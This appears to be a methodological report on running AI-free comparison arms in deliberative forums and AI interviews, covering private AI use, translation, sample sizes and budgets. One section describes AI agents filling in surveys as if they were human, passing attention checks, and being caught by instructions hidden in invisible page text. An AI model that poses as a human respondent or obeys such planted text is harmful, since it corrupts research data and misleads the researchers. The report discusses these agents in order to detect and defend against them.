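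With only 50 people, the true figure on Prolific could be from about 2% to 19%. The figure also covers only AI that helps to write answers. The paste records don't detect a participant who asks a chatbot to explain the question and then types an answer, though this is the private use most like a briefing chatbot. Self-reports can't be relied on to detect it either, since none of the 150 Prolific participants admitted to using AI, even those the paste records had flagged.

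Private AI use could affect what a program concludes about technology. The people Xu and Malkin flagged were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms, and less supportive of strict data rules. Their answers differed significantly on six of nine opinion questions. But 41 of the 46 flagged people came from Mechanical Turk, so the comparison is largely between two websites. Careless clicking could explain the differences as well as AI use could.

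Some survey answers may not come from a person. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents each fill in a survey about artificial intelligence 40 times. Human participants had earned £0.75 for the same survey. Three of the agents ran on a powerful home computer for only the cost of electricity, and the others cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey. A Global Dialogues session lasts up to an hour, so it may well pay more and make using an agent more tempting.

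Rilla and colleagues note that such agents still seem rare on most platforms. But these tests date from January and February 2026, and use could grow now that the agents cost so little. Traditional attention checks offer little protection. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) built agents on three small, freely available models. The agents passed the checks on the survey's text and image pages in all 600 runs.

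Automated respondents could bias the comparison as well as add noise. A human interviewer would probably catch many of them in a live conversation, while an AI interviewer might miss them. The two arms would then contain different proportions of real people, and the organisers could mistake the resulting difference in answers for an effect of AI on opinion. They should therefore check that each participant is a person before randomly assigning them to an arm, and check everyone in the same way.

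### Checks and their side effects

| Measure | What it achieves | Whom it may shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Asking people not to use AI | Costs nothing and stops some commercial agents | People whose agent fills in forms at their direction |
| Blocking copy and paste | Makes it harder to insert AI text | People who dictate or write in another program |
| Hidden instructions or tick-boxes | Catches some agents | Blind people whose screen reader finds the hidden text |
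| Live video | Shows that a person is present, but not what is on a second screen | People with slow connections or no private room |
| Telephone | Rules out pasting and reaches people who read little | Deaf people without a relay service |
| Supervised site | Lets staff see what people are using | People who can't travel |

When Xu and Malkin asked another 50 Prolific participants to avoid AI, the share they flagged fell from 8% to zero, although a difference of four people could be chance. The request had a clearer effect on commercial browser agents. In February 2026 tests, Claude's agent refused all 30 times when the survey asked for human answers, and Gemini's refused every version of the survey. Perplexity's completed the survey in 7 of 30 attempts but never promised to avoid AI.

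A blanket ban on AI would exclude people with disabilities who rely on it, such as someone who can't use a mouse and has an AI agent click the answers they choose. A better request would be: "Please don't ask AI what to think or let it write your answers. You may use dictation, a screen reader or any other aid you need."

Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27.5% of participants on Mechanical Turk may still have used a language model with pasting disabled, and 29% gave useless replies such as "yes" to an open question. They recommend allowing pasting and recording it. The recordings need careful interpretation. Xu and Malkin propose treating text entered without ordinary keystrokes as a warning sign. Claude's agent entered text this way, but some dictation software does too.

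The hidden traps have a similar flaw. An instruction hidden in an invisible part of the page caught all three free AI agents in every run that Rilla and colleagues tried. But web designers use the same technique to give screen-reader users extra information, so a blind participant might hear the trap and obey it. Panda and colleagues propose scrambling the labels in a page's code that agents use to navigate, but screen readers depend on such labels too. Organisers should test any of these defences with disabled people first. They should investigate failed checks and never exclude people automatically. Reading the open answers is a safer check, since they distinguished agents from people better than timing or ratings did.

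A supervised site offers the firmest control over AI use. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned university students in Copenhagen to a human or an AI interviewer. Everyone typed in the same chat window, and the human interviewers were in an adjacent room. The students used their own devices, so the setting discouraged private AI use but didn't make it impossible. A larger trial could supply the computers.

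Typed interviews with a human also let deaf participants take part without captions or an interpreter. But how free people feel to refuse a question may depend on whether the interviewer is a human or an AI. Only students with the AI interviewer used the skip button, 22 times in all. Forty-one interviews are too few to generalise from, but a trial should count skipped questions in each arm.

Bringing everyone to a site would exclude people with mobility problems or children to look after, many of whom can take part online. A program could bring in a few hundred participants, chosen at random from those willing to travel, and have the rest take part from home. If the difference between the arms is much larger on site than at home, private AI use in the AI-free arm is probably shrinking the difference at home.

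### What private use does to the result

Suppose the AI in a program raises support for a proposal by 0.5 points, and 30% of the AI-free arm privately use AI in the same way as the other arm. Those people's opinions move too, so the gap between the arms shrinks:

observed difference = true difference × (1 − share of the AI-free arm using AI)

Here that is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 points. To detect this smaller difference equally well, the trial needs a margin of error 0.7 times as wide. The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people, so the trial needs 1 ÷ 0.7², or about 2.04, times as many people.

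| Share of the AI-free arm using AI | A true difference of 0.5 appears as | Sample needed, compared with no private use |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.46 | 1.2 times |
| 30% | 0.35 | 2 times |
| 50% | 0.25 | 4 times |
| 84% | 0.08 | 39 times |

The 8% and 84% are the shares Xu and Malkin flagged on the two websites. The problem is manageable at 8%, but a trial would be pointless at 84%.

The formula assumes that private AI use has the same effect as using the program's AI. That is plausible for a briefing chatbot but makes little sense for an AI interviewer, because someone who asks ChatGPT for advice before talking to a human still hasn't had an AI interview. Private use may then influence answers in both arms, but one arm is still interviewed by an AI and the other by a human.

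People in the AI-supported arm may also ignore the AI, which shrinks the measured difference between the arms. In Meta's forum on glasses, only 57% of American participants used the briefing chatbot. If 30% of an AI-free arm used one at home, the arms would differ in chatbot use by just 27 percentage points. An effect of 0.5 points on people who use the chatbot would then appear as a difference of 0.14 points between the arms, and the trial would need almost 14 times as many people as one in which everybody followed their assignment. In India, where 85% used the chatbot, the trial would need roughly three times as many people with the same private use.

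Dilution is especially misleading when organisers hope to show that AI makes no difference. If the equivalence margin is 0.3 points, a true difference of 0.4 is too large to dismiss. But if 30% of the AI-free arm use AI anyway, the measured difference shrinks to 0.28, and organisers with a big enough trial would declare the arms equivalent. To rule out an effect of 0.3 on people who follow their assignment, they should tighten the margin to 0.21, which is 70% of 0.3.

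Analysts can also correct for the dilution by dividing by 0.7, much as they can for people who never attend a forum. The margin of error grows by the same proportion, so a result of 0.35 ± 0.30 becomes 0.50 ± 0.43. The correction depends on the 30% estimate being accurate, and people have reason to hide their AI use. If the organisers had found only 8%, they would report 0.38 instead of 0.50. They should publish the uncorrected comparison as the main result, along with corrected results for several plausible levels of private use.

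Exemptions shrink the measured difference between the arms, just as private use does. If 10% of the AI-free arm keep the AI under test because they need it, a difference of 0.5 points appears as 0.45, and the sample has to grow by 23%. If 30% of the others also use AI privately, only 63% of the arm is AI-free. The difference falls to 0.32 points, and the trial needs two and a half times as many people. The loss could be greater in group discussions, since one person's AI use can influence the whole group. Captions and dictation that both arms have don't affect this calculation, because they aren't part of what the trial compares.

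## How could the arms be kept comparable across many languages?

The programs have used between one language, in OpenAI's Model Spec study, and 70, in Claude's interviews. Meta's 2025 forums ran in English and Hindi. For Meta's 2022 forum, the platform records published by Gelauff and colleagues list 19 languages, while the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll* lists 23. Fourteen survey organisations recruited that forum's participants.

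A human team has to hire new people for each language, even if few participants speak it. Claude could already converse in many languages, so each extra one probably took Anthropic little work. An AI-free arm gives up that advantage and is hardest to build in languages with few professional translators, interpreters and interviewers. Those are also the languages where AI added the most coverage and tends to make the most mistakes.

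OpenAI avoided much of the difficulty by showing everyone the same English text. This would keep two arms comparable, but OpenAI acknowledges that requiring people to read English introduced selection bias. A trial run this way couldn't show how AI affects people who don't read English.

### From the briefing to the coded answers

Keeping the arms comparable starts with translating the briefing and the survey. Major international surveys use a team procedure called TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation). *Evaluating the Feasibility of Using ChatGPT for Cross-cultural Survey Translation* (Sorato and Zavala-Rojas, 2025) describes the steps. Two translators each draft a full translation or half of one, then compare options with a reviewer. An adjudicator makes the final decisions, and the team tests the translation before the main survey. The process is slow,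 but it can cover many languages. Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* (2026) reports 49 language versions for 35 countries. Translating fixed text is therefore not the main obstacle to an AI-free arm.

A language model can draft a translation in minutes, but it makes different mistakes from human translators. Sorato and Zavala-Rojas had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, translate 26 deliberately difficult survey items from English into German. Most of the output was close to the human version, but the model translated "extremely" as "extrem", which can suggest excess in German, instead of the human team's more neutral "äußerst". It also left out the feminine forms of job titles and translated some interviewer instructions too literally. Five specialists compared the versions without knowing which was which, and GPT's came out ahead on five of the 26 items. A current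 model would probably do better. Comparing drafts by two human translators works because they are likely to make different mistakes, but two drafts from the same model may share a mistake.

Checking can begin before the English text is final. Dorer (2011) describes "advance translation", in which translators work on a draft questionnaire to find wording that will cause problems in other languages. AI can help too, though people would still have to find the problems it misses. In *LLMs for survey pretesting* (2026), the best method found 75% of the problems that researchers had planted in 20 questions, with few false alarms.

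Many projects also translate the text back into English and compare it with the original. *RealityTest* (2026), a multilingual survey about how people find out whether they are talking to an AI, used a model to translate in both directions and had a researcher review the result. Back-translation catches a missing sentence, but it would probably miss "extrem wichtig", which comes back as "extremely important". *The Alignment Veto* (2025) had three reviewers per language consider a more useful question, whether people would respond to the translation as they would to the English. The reviewers can only predict this, so a pretest with real respondents is still necessary.

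Finding moderators is harder because they have to be available while the discussion is running. Meta's 2022 forum used 1,736 room-hours, and a typical participant was scheduled for five hours. If half the rooms had been AI-free, each with its own moderator and all running at the same time, the organisers would have needed about 174 moderators, or nine per language. The Finnish trial needed moderators in only two languages, Finnish and Swedish. A program in 19 languages would also need trainers who could judge in each language whether a moderator was staying neutral.

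A poor software setting can do more damage than a poor moderator because it affects every room in a language rather than one room at a time. The Stanford platform needs separate prompts and a separate list of banned words for each language. If a word on the list is harmless in one region's dialect, every group from that region could have to vote needlessly on whether someone was abusive. Native speakers from several regions should check the prompts and the list before either arm uses them.

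Human interpreters in the expert sessions tend to shorten or leave things out when they fall behind. An AI interpreter can mishear a name or number and pass it on in a fluent sentence. If participants in both arms hear the same interpretation, neither kind of error can favour one arm. Organisers could also give each language its own panel of experts, shared by both arms, so that the panels differ only between languages.

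Translating participants' answers for the analysts can also distort them. Human translators and models may both tidy up hesitant or ungrammatical replies, and a model can also invent a plausible meaning for a phrase it doesn't recognise. It is safest to have native speakers code the original answers and to translate only the quotations that will be published.

A classifier used to code responses may work better in some languages than in others. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026) warns that uneven classifier performance, survey translation, and different habits of expressing opinions in public can all distort country rankings. Human coding may also vary by language if, for example, the Hindi team applies the codebook more strictly than the Spanish team.

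Anthropic reports that 18% of the people Claude interviewed in Sub-Saharan Africa had no concerns about AI, compared with 8% in North America. Anthropic suggests that early adopters in the region may be especially enthusiastic and that AI may not yet seem a threat to their jobs. But Claude may also have missed concerns that people expressed indirectly or in a language it handled less well. Native speakers could check for missed concerns by reading all of the region's "no concerns" interviews (roughly 360 of about 2,000).

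### When the translation differs between the arms

Suppose the AI-supported arm gets a machine-translated survey and the AI-free arm gets a human translation. German participants in the first arm see "extrem wichtig" at the end of the scale, and those in the second see "äußerst wichtig". If the first sounds stronger, fewer people will choose it. The organisers might conclude that talking to a chatbot made people care less about the issue, when the chatbot had no effect. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because everyone in an arm reads the same translation. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the error.

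An experiment in Germany shows that translation differences are a realistic risk to comparability. In *The Influence of Translator Backgrounds and Machine Translation on Statistical Properties*, Tsai, Lechner and colleagues (2026) had 16 professional translators and 16 social scientists translate an English questionnaire into German. Each translated some items from scratch and corrected a machine translation of others. About 250 people then answered each version. The average answers varied between versions, sometimes substantially.

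Some of that variation would have occurred even with identical wording. With 250 people per version, two averages can easily differ by up to 0.18 standard deviations by chance, or about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 if the standard deviation is 3 points. But the differences also followed a pattern. Versions based on corrected machine translation varied less and came closer to the official German translation. Among the versions written from scratch, those by the social scientists were more likely to produce unusual results.

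This suggests preparing one human-checked set of materials and using it in both arms. The set can start from a machine draft. In *European Quality of Life Survey (EQLS) 2026* (2026), the translation company cApStAn describes combining machine and human translations into 25 languages, then having people reconcile and proofread them. Checkers need to look for mistakes as well as polish the text, because Tsai and colleagues found that uncorrected machine errors could bias the answers systematically.

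The shared set should include the briefing, the survey, the ready-made prompts and an interviewer's planned questions. Participants in both arms will then read any error that remains, so it can't by itself make one arm look more favourable to AI. It can still hide a real difference, for example if a question is so confusing that people in both arms answer almost at random.

Organisers can't prepare what a chatbot or AI interviewer will write during a conversation, and they shouldn't try to correct it for the trial. If Claude's follow-up questions are clumsy in Hausa, the comparison should include that, because it is part of how Claude interviews Hausa speakers.

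If the arms share materials, comparing them does not test the effect of machine translation. The experiment suggested earlier for the Global Dialogues could measure that effect by randomly assigning people to human or machine translation.

Such an experiment needs several translations of each kind. With only one of each, a difference might reflect one translator's odd choice of word rather than the kind of translation. The German project's data record, *DFG-Project TransBack*, lists an official translation and one by ChatGPT alongside the 32 others. The single ChatGPT version is useful for spotting problems, but it can't represent machine translation in general.

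### Where machine translation still fails

In widely used languages, human translation is no longer reliably better than machine translation. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) looked at how human translations had ranked against machine systems in the field's main annual evaluation. Human translations came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three tested in 2024, which were English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese. Specialists marked errors in 19% to 42% of the human-translated segments in those three pairs. Human translations in an AI-free arm would therefore be an imperfect standard for measuring the AI.

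Machine translation is much worse for languages with little translated text for a model to learn from. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) tested a new system built for 1,600 languages against the strongest existing systems. It counted a language as low-resource if fewer than a million sentences with translations were available. Human raters scored translations from better-resourced into low-resource languages on a five-point scale, giving the new system an average of 2.99 and the existing systems 1.61. In the opposite direction, the averages were 3.26 and 2.69.

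AI may thus be safer for translating participants' answers into English than for translating the questions into their language. An English-speaking organiser who reads the answers sees only the translations into English, which are easier for AI to get right. Those answers may look sensible even when the participants had to guess what the question meant.

Translation quality is also hard to judge. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that human reviewers agreed much less with each other in low-resource languages, so a program can't rely on just one bilingual reviewer. Automatic scores don't replace human reviewers. When Kim and colleagues swapped names in reference translations, such as one painter's for another's, even the best-performing metric gave a higher score with the wrong name in 23% of cases. In a survey about AI companies, a similar error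 could attribute a policy to the wrong firm.

*M-GATE* (2026) measures how much meaning survives when a model translates English into another language and back. According to the paper, a low score can come from a weak model or from a language that is inherently hard to translate to and from English. The cause doesn't matter much when choosing where to run a trial, because participants face poor text either way.

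Most of this evidence concerns the quality of the text, not how people answer. A project in Japan should help show whether translation affects answers. *大規模言語モデルの翻訳を評価する大規模共同研究* (Yamada, Kosugi and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for 43 researchers to compare human and AI translations of 24 psychological questionnaires. Experts and ordinary respondents will judge the wording, and the researchers will test whether both versions measure the same thing.

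### Which languages should have both arms?

Organisers should calculate the AI effect within each language, as the difference between the two arms, and then average the results across languages. People in some countries tend to choose the ends of a scale more often than people elsewhere, but this affects both arms in a country and mostly cancels out. It would not cancel out if the AI-free arm contained mainly Spanish speakers and the AI-supported arm mainly Hindi speakers.

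There are four ways to decide which languages get both arms:

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Both arms in every language | No language is left out | Needs staff in every language, and many arms would be tiny |
| Both arms in a chosen set | Enough people and good staff in each language | Says less about the others |
| A different set each year | Covers more languages over time | The AI changes between years |
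| Bilingual people, randomly assigned an arm and a language | Separates the effect of the language from that of the country | Bilingual people may differ from those who speak one language |

Putting both arms in every language works for a forum in two languages but not for one in 70. The 80,508 people Claude interviewed average out to about 1,150 per language, but about 23,000 of them lived in North America, so some languages must have had far fewer. In a language with 40 participants, 20 in each arm, the difference between the arms on a yes-or-no question would have a margin of error of about 31 percentage points.

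A chosen set of languages is more practical, provided it isn't limited to those where moderators are easy to find. Organisers could group their languages by region and by how much translated text exists, then draw at least one at random from each group. If they can't find staff for a language drawn, they should say so in the report before replacing it with an easier one.

Testing only in English would be risky even if the other languages were as widely spoken as French. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave several models a political questionnaire in three languages. On the social axis, which runs from −10 to 10, Mistral Large's score differed by about 2.3 points between English and a machine-translated French version. The broad pattern also appeared with the official translations, although some results depended on the translation. The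 study measured the models' own answers, not their effect on people, but a model that answers differently in French might also interview differently in French.

Rotation suits the Global Dialogues, because the Collective Intelligence Project repeats a core set of questions in every round. It could test the same two languages every year, plus four new ones each time, which would cover 22 languages in five years. Results from the two permanent languages would show how much the AI effect changes as models are replaced. This would only partly solve the problem of comparing languages tested in different years, because a new model may improve a lot in Hausa and hardly at all in Spanish.

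Bilingual participants can help explain a difference between languages. Suppose AI raises support for a proposal more among Hindi speakers in India than among English speakers in the United States. The cause could be the language or another difference between the countries. A program could randomly assign Indians who are comfortable in both languages to Hindi or English, and to the AI-supported or AI-free arm. If the AI effect is again larger in Hindi, the language itself probably plays a part. This design is better suited to a follow-up study than to the main trial because it excludes people who speak only Hindi, who are the most likely to depend on a Hindi version.

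### An example with six languages

A trial in six languages is realistic. In August 2024, the Stanford platform hosted a Deliberative Poll on antimicrobial resistance with 1,495 people in six countries and six languages. The poll took 301 room-hours. A similar event with half its rooms AI-free would need human moderators for about 150 room-hours, or 25 per language. Since each participant was scheduled for 3.8 hours, each language would need about seven moderators if all the rooms met at once, plus a few in reserve.

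Suppose a program recruits 250 people in each of the languages below and assigns half to each arm. Everyone reads the same checked materials in their own language. The last column gives invented results for one proposal, rated from 0 to 10.

| Language and country | Reason for including it | AI effect on support |
|---|---|---|
| English, United States | Needs no translation | 0.0 |
| Spanish, Mexico | Plenty of translated text to learn from | +0.2 |
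| Hindi, India | Already used in Meta's forums | −0.3 |
| Arabic, Egypt | Written and spoken forms differ widely | +0.5 |
| Hausa, Nigeria | Many speakers, but less translated text | +1.6 |
| Hiligaynon, Philippines | Speech recognition had trouble with it in 2023 | +0.4 |

If the changes in ratings have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the margin of error in each language is at least 0.9 points. Only the Hausa result is clearly different from zero. The average across all six languages is +0.4, with a margin of error of about 0.35, so the program can conclude that AI slightly raised average support among these participants.

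The company can't yet conclude that AI is especially persuasive in Hausa, because the largest of six noisy results will often look impressive. The AI-free arm also depends on about seven Hausa moderators. If they were unusually discouraging, support would be lower in their rooms and the AI effect would look larger. Repeating the trial with new moderators would be more informative than adding participants to the same rooms.

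The margin of 0.35 applies only to the six languages tested. To draw conclusions about other languages, the program has to allow for the effect varying from language to language. If it had drawn the six at random from a longer list, it would estimate from the table's results that the average effect across the whole list is 0.4 points, give or take 0.7, so the true average could be zero or slightly negative. For any single untested language on that list, the plausible range is wider, from about −1 to +2 points.

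Even with unlimited participants in the same six languages, the margin for the whole list would still be about 0.5 points, because six languages are a small sample. Spreading the same 1,500 people over 12 languages would achieve roughly the same margin. If the aim is to learn about AI in many languages, adding languages is therefore better than enlarging the groups, as long as the program can find enough good translators and moderators.

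In this example, the organisers picked the languages for particular reasons, so even the wider margins are only a rough guide. The Spanish result is some evidence about Portuguese, which is closely related and also has plenty of translated text. The six languages' results provide little evidence about Central Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. When *Omnilingual MT* tested translation from Hausa into Kanuri in Arabic script, both the new system and the existing one mostly received the lowest possible rating. A program that interviews Kanuri speakers with AI should report their answers separately and state that nobody has tested how the AI affected them.

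## What would an AI-free arm cost?

For a forum the size of Meta's in October 2023, an AI-free arm would add roughly $110,000, less than a quarter of which would pay for human moderators. A trial with a thousand interviews conducted by people would cost Anthropic about $170,000, whereas replacing Claude with human interviewers in all 80,508 interviews would cost more than $4 million. These estimates depend on assumed wages, because published budgets rarely show what moderators cost.

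### Moderators by the hour

Gelauff and colleagues list the room-hours for every large event on the Stanford platform. If a moderator earns $60 an hour and each hour in a room requires another hour and a half of paid training and preparation, a room-hour costs $150 ($60 × 2.5).

| Forum | Room-hours | Moderators in every room | Moderators in half the rooms | Moderators needed at once for half the rooms |
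|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022, metaverse | 1,736 | $260,000 | $130,000 | 174 |
| October 2023, chatbots | 328 | $49,000 | $25,000 | 43 |
| October 2024, AI agents | 178 | $27,000 | $13,000 | 30 |
| November 2025, AI agents | 88 | $13,000 | $7,000 | 18 |

The sums are modest because one moderator serves about ten people at a time. In 2023, participants spent a total of 3,243 hours in discussion over those 328 room-hours, an average of 9.9 people per room. Moderation therefore costs about $15 per participant per hour.

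The last column shows a separate limit, which money only partly removes. It is the room-hours divided by the scheduled hours per participant, assuming all the rooms meet at the same time. For 2023, that means finding 43 people, about 11 per language, who can moderate neutrally and are free on the same weekend.

Running the rooms in two shifts, with every moderator working both, would cut the cost from $25,000 to about $17,000 because only 22 moderators would need training. Training matters because, under the assumptions above, each moderator in 2023 would have spent 5.7 hours preparing for 3.8 hours in the rooms. But both arms would have to follow the same timetable, and each moderator's habits would affect more of the results.

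A program that keeps the platform's queue and timers in both arms needs observers, not moderators. Observers for half the 2023 rooms would cost about $15,000, including half an hour of preparation per room-hour. Events with automated rooms also need staff. According to Gelauff and colleagues, a few administrators and helpers usually supervise an event, along with at least one person on the help desk.

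### What real budgets suggest

Public deliberation is expensive. British citizens' assemblies cost between £150,000 and £750,000, according to *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?*, a guide by Involve, a charity that runs them. DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly* reports costs from $47,500 for a small local assembly in Brazil to several million euros for a national one in France.

An AI-free arm would share most of its costs with the rest of the program. *Deliberative Polling*, a guide from the New Jersey transport planning agency NJTPA, divides the cost of a Deliberative Poll into the initial poll, the educational materials, the moderated discussions and the final analysis. Only the discussions and the analysis would need to cost much more with an added arm.

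The cost of the moderated discussions alone is hard to find. The Herald's *Scotland's first citizens' assembly cost £10,000 per opinion* reports that the largest item in that assembly's budget was £519,000 for contracts covering recruitment, design, facilitation and advertising together.

A later Scottish assembly, on climate change, provides a rough check on the $150. Stotles' *Scotland's Climate Assembly Design and Faciltation* lists a contract worth £299,430, and the Scottish Government's *Scotland's Climate Assembly* describes an assembly of 106 members held entirely online over seven weekends. The contract comes to about £2,800 per member. If each weekend took ten hours, that is about £40 per member per hour, compared with the $15 assumed here. The contract also covered designing the whole assembly, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but professional facilitators could easily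 cost three times the estimate.

An arm without AI doesn't have to meet in person, so organisers can at least avoid paying for a venue. The first Scottish assembly held four of its six planned in-person meetings before the pandemic moved it online. It cost £938,000 instead of the budgeted £1.37 million, mainly because it held fewer meetings in person, according to the Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland*.

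The closest figure to a price for a whole trial is the $992,910 requested from the US National Science Foundation in a proposal from Kentucky, *Improving Service and Resource Distribution Programs through Public Deliberation* (Gastil and Manata, 2023). Gastil and Manata planned to recruit 3,360 people in 420 groups, at about $296 per person, to compare two styles of facilitation in person, by video and in online discussions without a fixed meeting time. They wanted to make deliberation affordable for local governments, and they note that a single Deliberative Poll can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

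Even large budgets can leave out part of the cost. Fort Collins, Colorado, paid $150,000 for its assembly, but New America's *Dollars for Democracy* puts the total value at close to $500,000 once donations and volunteered staff time are included. A company that lends its own researchers to a trial should include their time in the cost.

### The price of an interpreter for everyone

The 2021 Global Assembly on climate change shows how much staff time human language support takes when participants don't share a language. About 100 people from around the world met for 68 hours of online sessions. Global Assembly's *Facilitation Guide of the 2021 Core Assembly* describes a facilitator and a notetaker for each group of four to six members.

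Every member also had a local host organisation. Under Global Assembly's *Terms of Reference for Community Hosts*, each host was to receive $3,500 and pass $700 of it to the member. The other $2,800 covered recruitment, translated materials, technical help and live interpreting during a planned 80 hours of sessions. Even if all $2,800 went on the sessions, that would be only $35 an hour.

At that rate, giving half of Meta's 2022 participants a personal interpreter for five hours each would have cost about $690,000. Grouping them by language instead, with a moderator in every room, would have cost $130,000. An AI-free arm should therefore use single-language rooms wherever possible.

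Hiring in poorer countries would probably not save organisers much. *A Global Citizens' Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Mellier and Wilson, 2023) reports that the Global Assembly paid its team by role, not by location. The paper also mentions that notetakers made "liberal use of Google Translate", so even this unusually labour-intensive event would not have counted as AI-free.

### A budget for one forum

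The table below estimates the cost of adding an AI-free arm to a forum with 1,545 participants, as in 2023, and a briefing chatbot like the one in the 2025 forum on glasses. Half of the participants go without AI. All the rates are assumptions.

| Item | Calculation | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and participant payments | Nobody extra | $0 |
| Interpretation | Each country deliberates in its own language | $0 |
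| Moderators or observers | 164 room-hours at $150 | $24,600 |
| Staff to answer questions about the briefing | 10 minutes for each of 770 people at $60 an hour | $7,700 |
| Human captioners, scribes and sign-language interpreters | 20 people for 3.8 hours at $100 an hour | $7,600 |
| Coding one open comment per participant | Two coders, two minutes each, at $60 an hour | $6,200 |
| Second survey for invited people who didn't attend | 2,429 people at $10 | $24,300 |
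| Researcher | Four months at $10,000 | $40,000 |
| **Total** | | **About $110,000** |

If moderators cost three times as much, the total rises to about $160,000. Other costs could also rise. Citizens in Power's *Citizens' Jury and Citizens' Assembly cost calculator* lists facilitator training, technical support, braille and childcare separately. Childcare and technical support should cost the same in both arms, so they belong in the forum's ordinary budget.

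The follow-up survey costs almost as much as the moderators, but some trials don't need it. If the AI only operates during the event, organisers can assign people to arms at random in advance and keep the assignments secret until people log in. Nobody can then stay away because of their arm, so organisers can leave people who never arrive out of the comparison without biasing it. The platform already releases the link to the rooms only a few minutes before the start.

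This also keeps the sample small. Counting absentees dilutes the difference between the arms, just as private AI use does, so at a turnout of 39% the trial would need about 2.6 times as many invitations. A trial of a briefing chatbot has to count absentees, because people use the chatbot before they decide whether to turn up.

### How many people a trial needs

Whether $110,000 is well spent depends on whether the trial can detect a difference that matters. The usual formula for comparing two averages is:

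people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × standard deviation² ÷ difference²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. If the standard deviation is 3 points, a program needs about 565 people per arm to detect a difference of 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which is about half the size of the largest effects of the 2023 forum.

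Larger effects would be cheaper to detect, but organisers shouldn't plan for the 1.30-point change in *DeliberationBench*, because it measures how much people changed regardless of direction. If they planned for an effect that large, they would recruit only 84 people per arm and would probably miss a difference of half a point.

Two adjustments pull the 565 in opposite directions. People's opinions before the event help to predict their opinions afterwards, so analysts can remove some of the variation. With a correlation of 0.6, the requirement falls by 36% (0.6²), to about 360 people. But people in the same room hear the same arguments and become more alike, so ten people in one room provide less information than ten people in ten rooms. The correction is:

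design effect = 1 + (group size − 1) × share of variation between rooms

If differences between rooms account for 5% of the variation in ratings, groups of ten have a design effect of 1.45, which raises the required sample again, to about 525 people per arm, or 53 rooms. If the standard deviation is also 4 points instead of 3, the required sample is about 930 people per arm. Private AI use would increase it further, by the factors given earlier.

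No country had more than 414 participants in 2023, which is enough for two arms of about 200 people each. A trial of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 points or more. Chang and colleagues report that 9.4% of the people YouGov interviewed ended up taking part. To get 1,050 participants per country at that rate, YouGov would have had to interview about 11,100 adults in each, instead of 4,000.

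Meta would therefore have to pool countries. With all 1,545 participants, it could detect an average difference as small as about 0.41 points. The result would describe the four countries as a group, so an effect that raised support in Brazil and lowered it in Germany could cancel out in the average. The two forums of November 2025 together had 1,083 participants, just enough to detect a difference of half a point, but only on questions included in both.

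Showing that AI makes no important difference is much harder. With an equivalence margin of 0.3 points and the same adjustments, a trial needs about 1,950 people per arm, even if the true difference is zero. That is two and a half forums of the 2023 size. A company that wants to declare its AI harmless would probably need several years to collect the evidence.

Some people will also leave early. In 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, dropout was higher among young people, racial minorities, people with less permanent housing and people with the least education (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025, *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*). Some organisers select an entire second panel as a reserve and pay its members to attend the first day. In a trial, a reserve can keep the group at ten when someone leaves, but analysts still have to count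 the person who left.

### Why interviews cost more

At $150 an hour, a 15-minute one-on-one interview costs $37.50. At the same rate, moderating one person's entire weekend in the 2023 forum would have cost about $31, because each moderator's time was shared among ten people.

People also have to read and code the interview transcripts. If two coders each spend ten minutes on every transcript at $60 an hour, coding adds $20 per interview. The forum's main results are ratings, which need no coding.

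The three-arm trial suggested earlier would compare Claude with human interviewers and a fixed questionnaire, using 1,000 people in each arm. The human interviews would cost $37,500, coding all 3,000 sets of answers would cost $60,000, and the panel would cost $10 per person. With the cost of the same researcher as before, the total would be about $170,000.

Replacing Claude with people throughout the December 2025 study would have cost about $3 million for interviewers and $1.6 million for coders. The interviews took one week. If each interviewer could manage 20 hours of conversation that week, Anthropic would have needed about a thousand interviewers, working in 70 languages. People could not realistically have run that study. This is the best argument for AI interviews, and it is also why an AI-free arm has to be a sample rather than a repeat of the whole study.

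Interviews have one statistical advantage because participants don't influence each other, but interviewers can still affect the answers. If 20 people conduct 50 interviews each, and differences between interviewers account for 1% of the variation in answers, the design effect in that arm is 1.49. With 50 interviewers conducting 20 interviews each, it falls to 1.19, but 30 more people need training.

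### Cheaper designs

The forum figures in this table assume 1,545 participants, as in 2023.

| Design | What it saves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of participants in the AI-free arm | Half the moderator costs | The smallest detectable difference rises from 0.41 to 0.48 points |
| A tenth in the AI-free arm | Four-fifths of the moderator costs | It rises to 0.69 points |
| One AI step at a time | Most of the staff | The combined effect of all the steps |
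| One AI-free arm shared by three companies | A third of the participants | Each company's choice of topic and questions |
| Human analysis of a random subset of answers | All the extra participants | Any effect of AI on what people say |

The quarter-sized arm is good value because it halves the number of moderators and loses only 15% in precision. A tenth-sized arm is too small for a single forum. A fixed budget gives the most precision when the ratio of the arms' sizes is the square root of the inverse ratio of their costs per place. If an AI-free place costs four times as much as an AI-supported one, the AI-supported arm should be twice as large as the AI-free arm.

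Testing one step at a time suits Meta, which holds its forums every year. The briefing chatbot is the obvious step to test first, since replacing it takes only an index and some staff time. But separate trials can't show whether the steps reinforce each other, and Meta would probably have changed the first trial's model by the time it ran the second.

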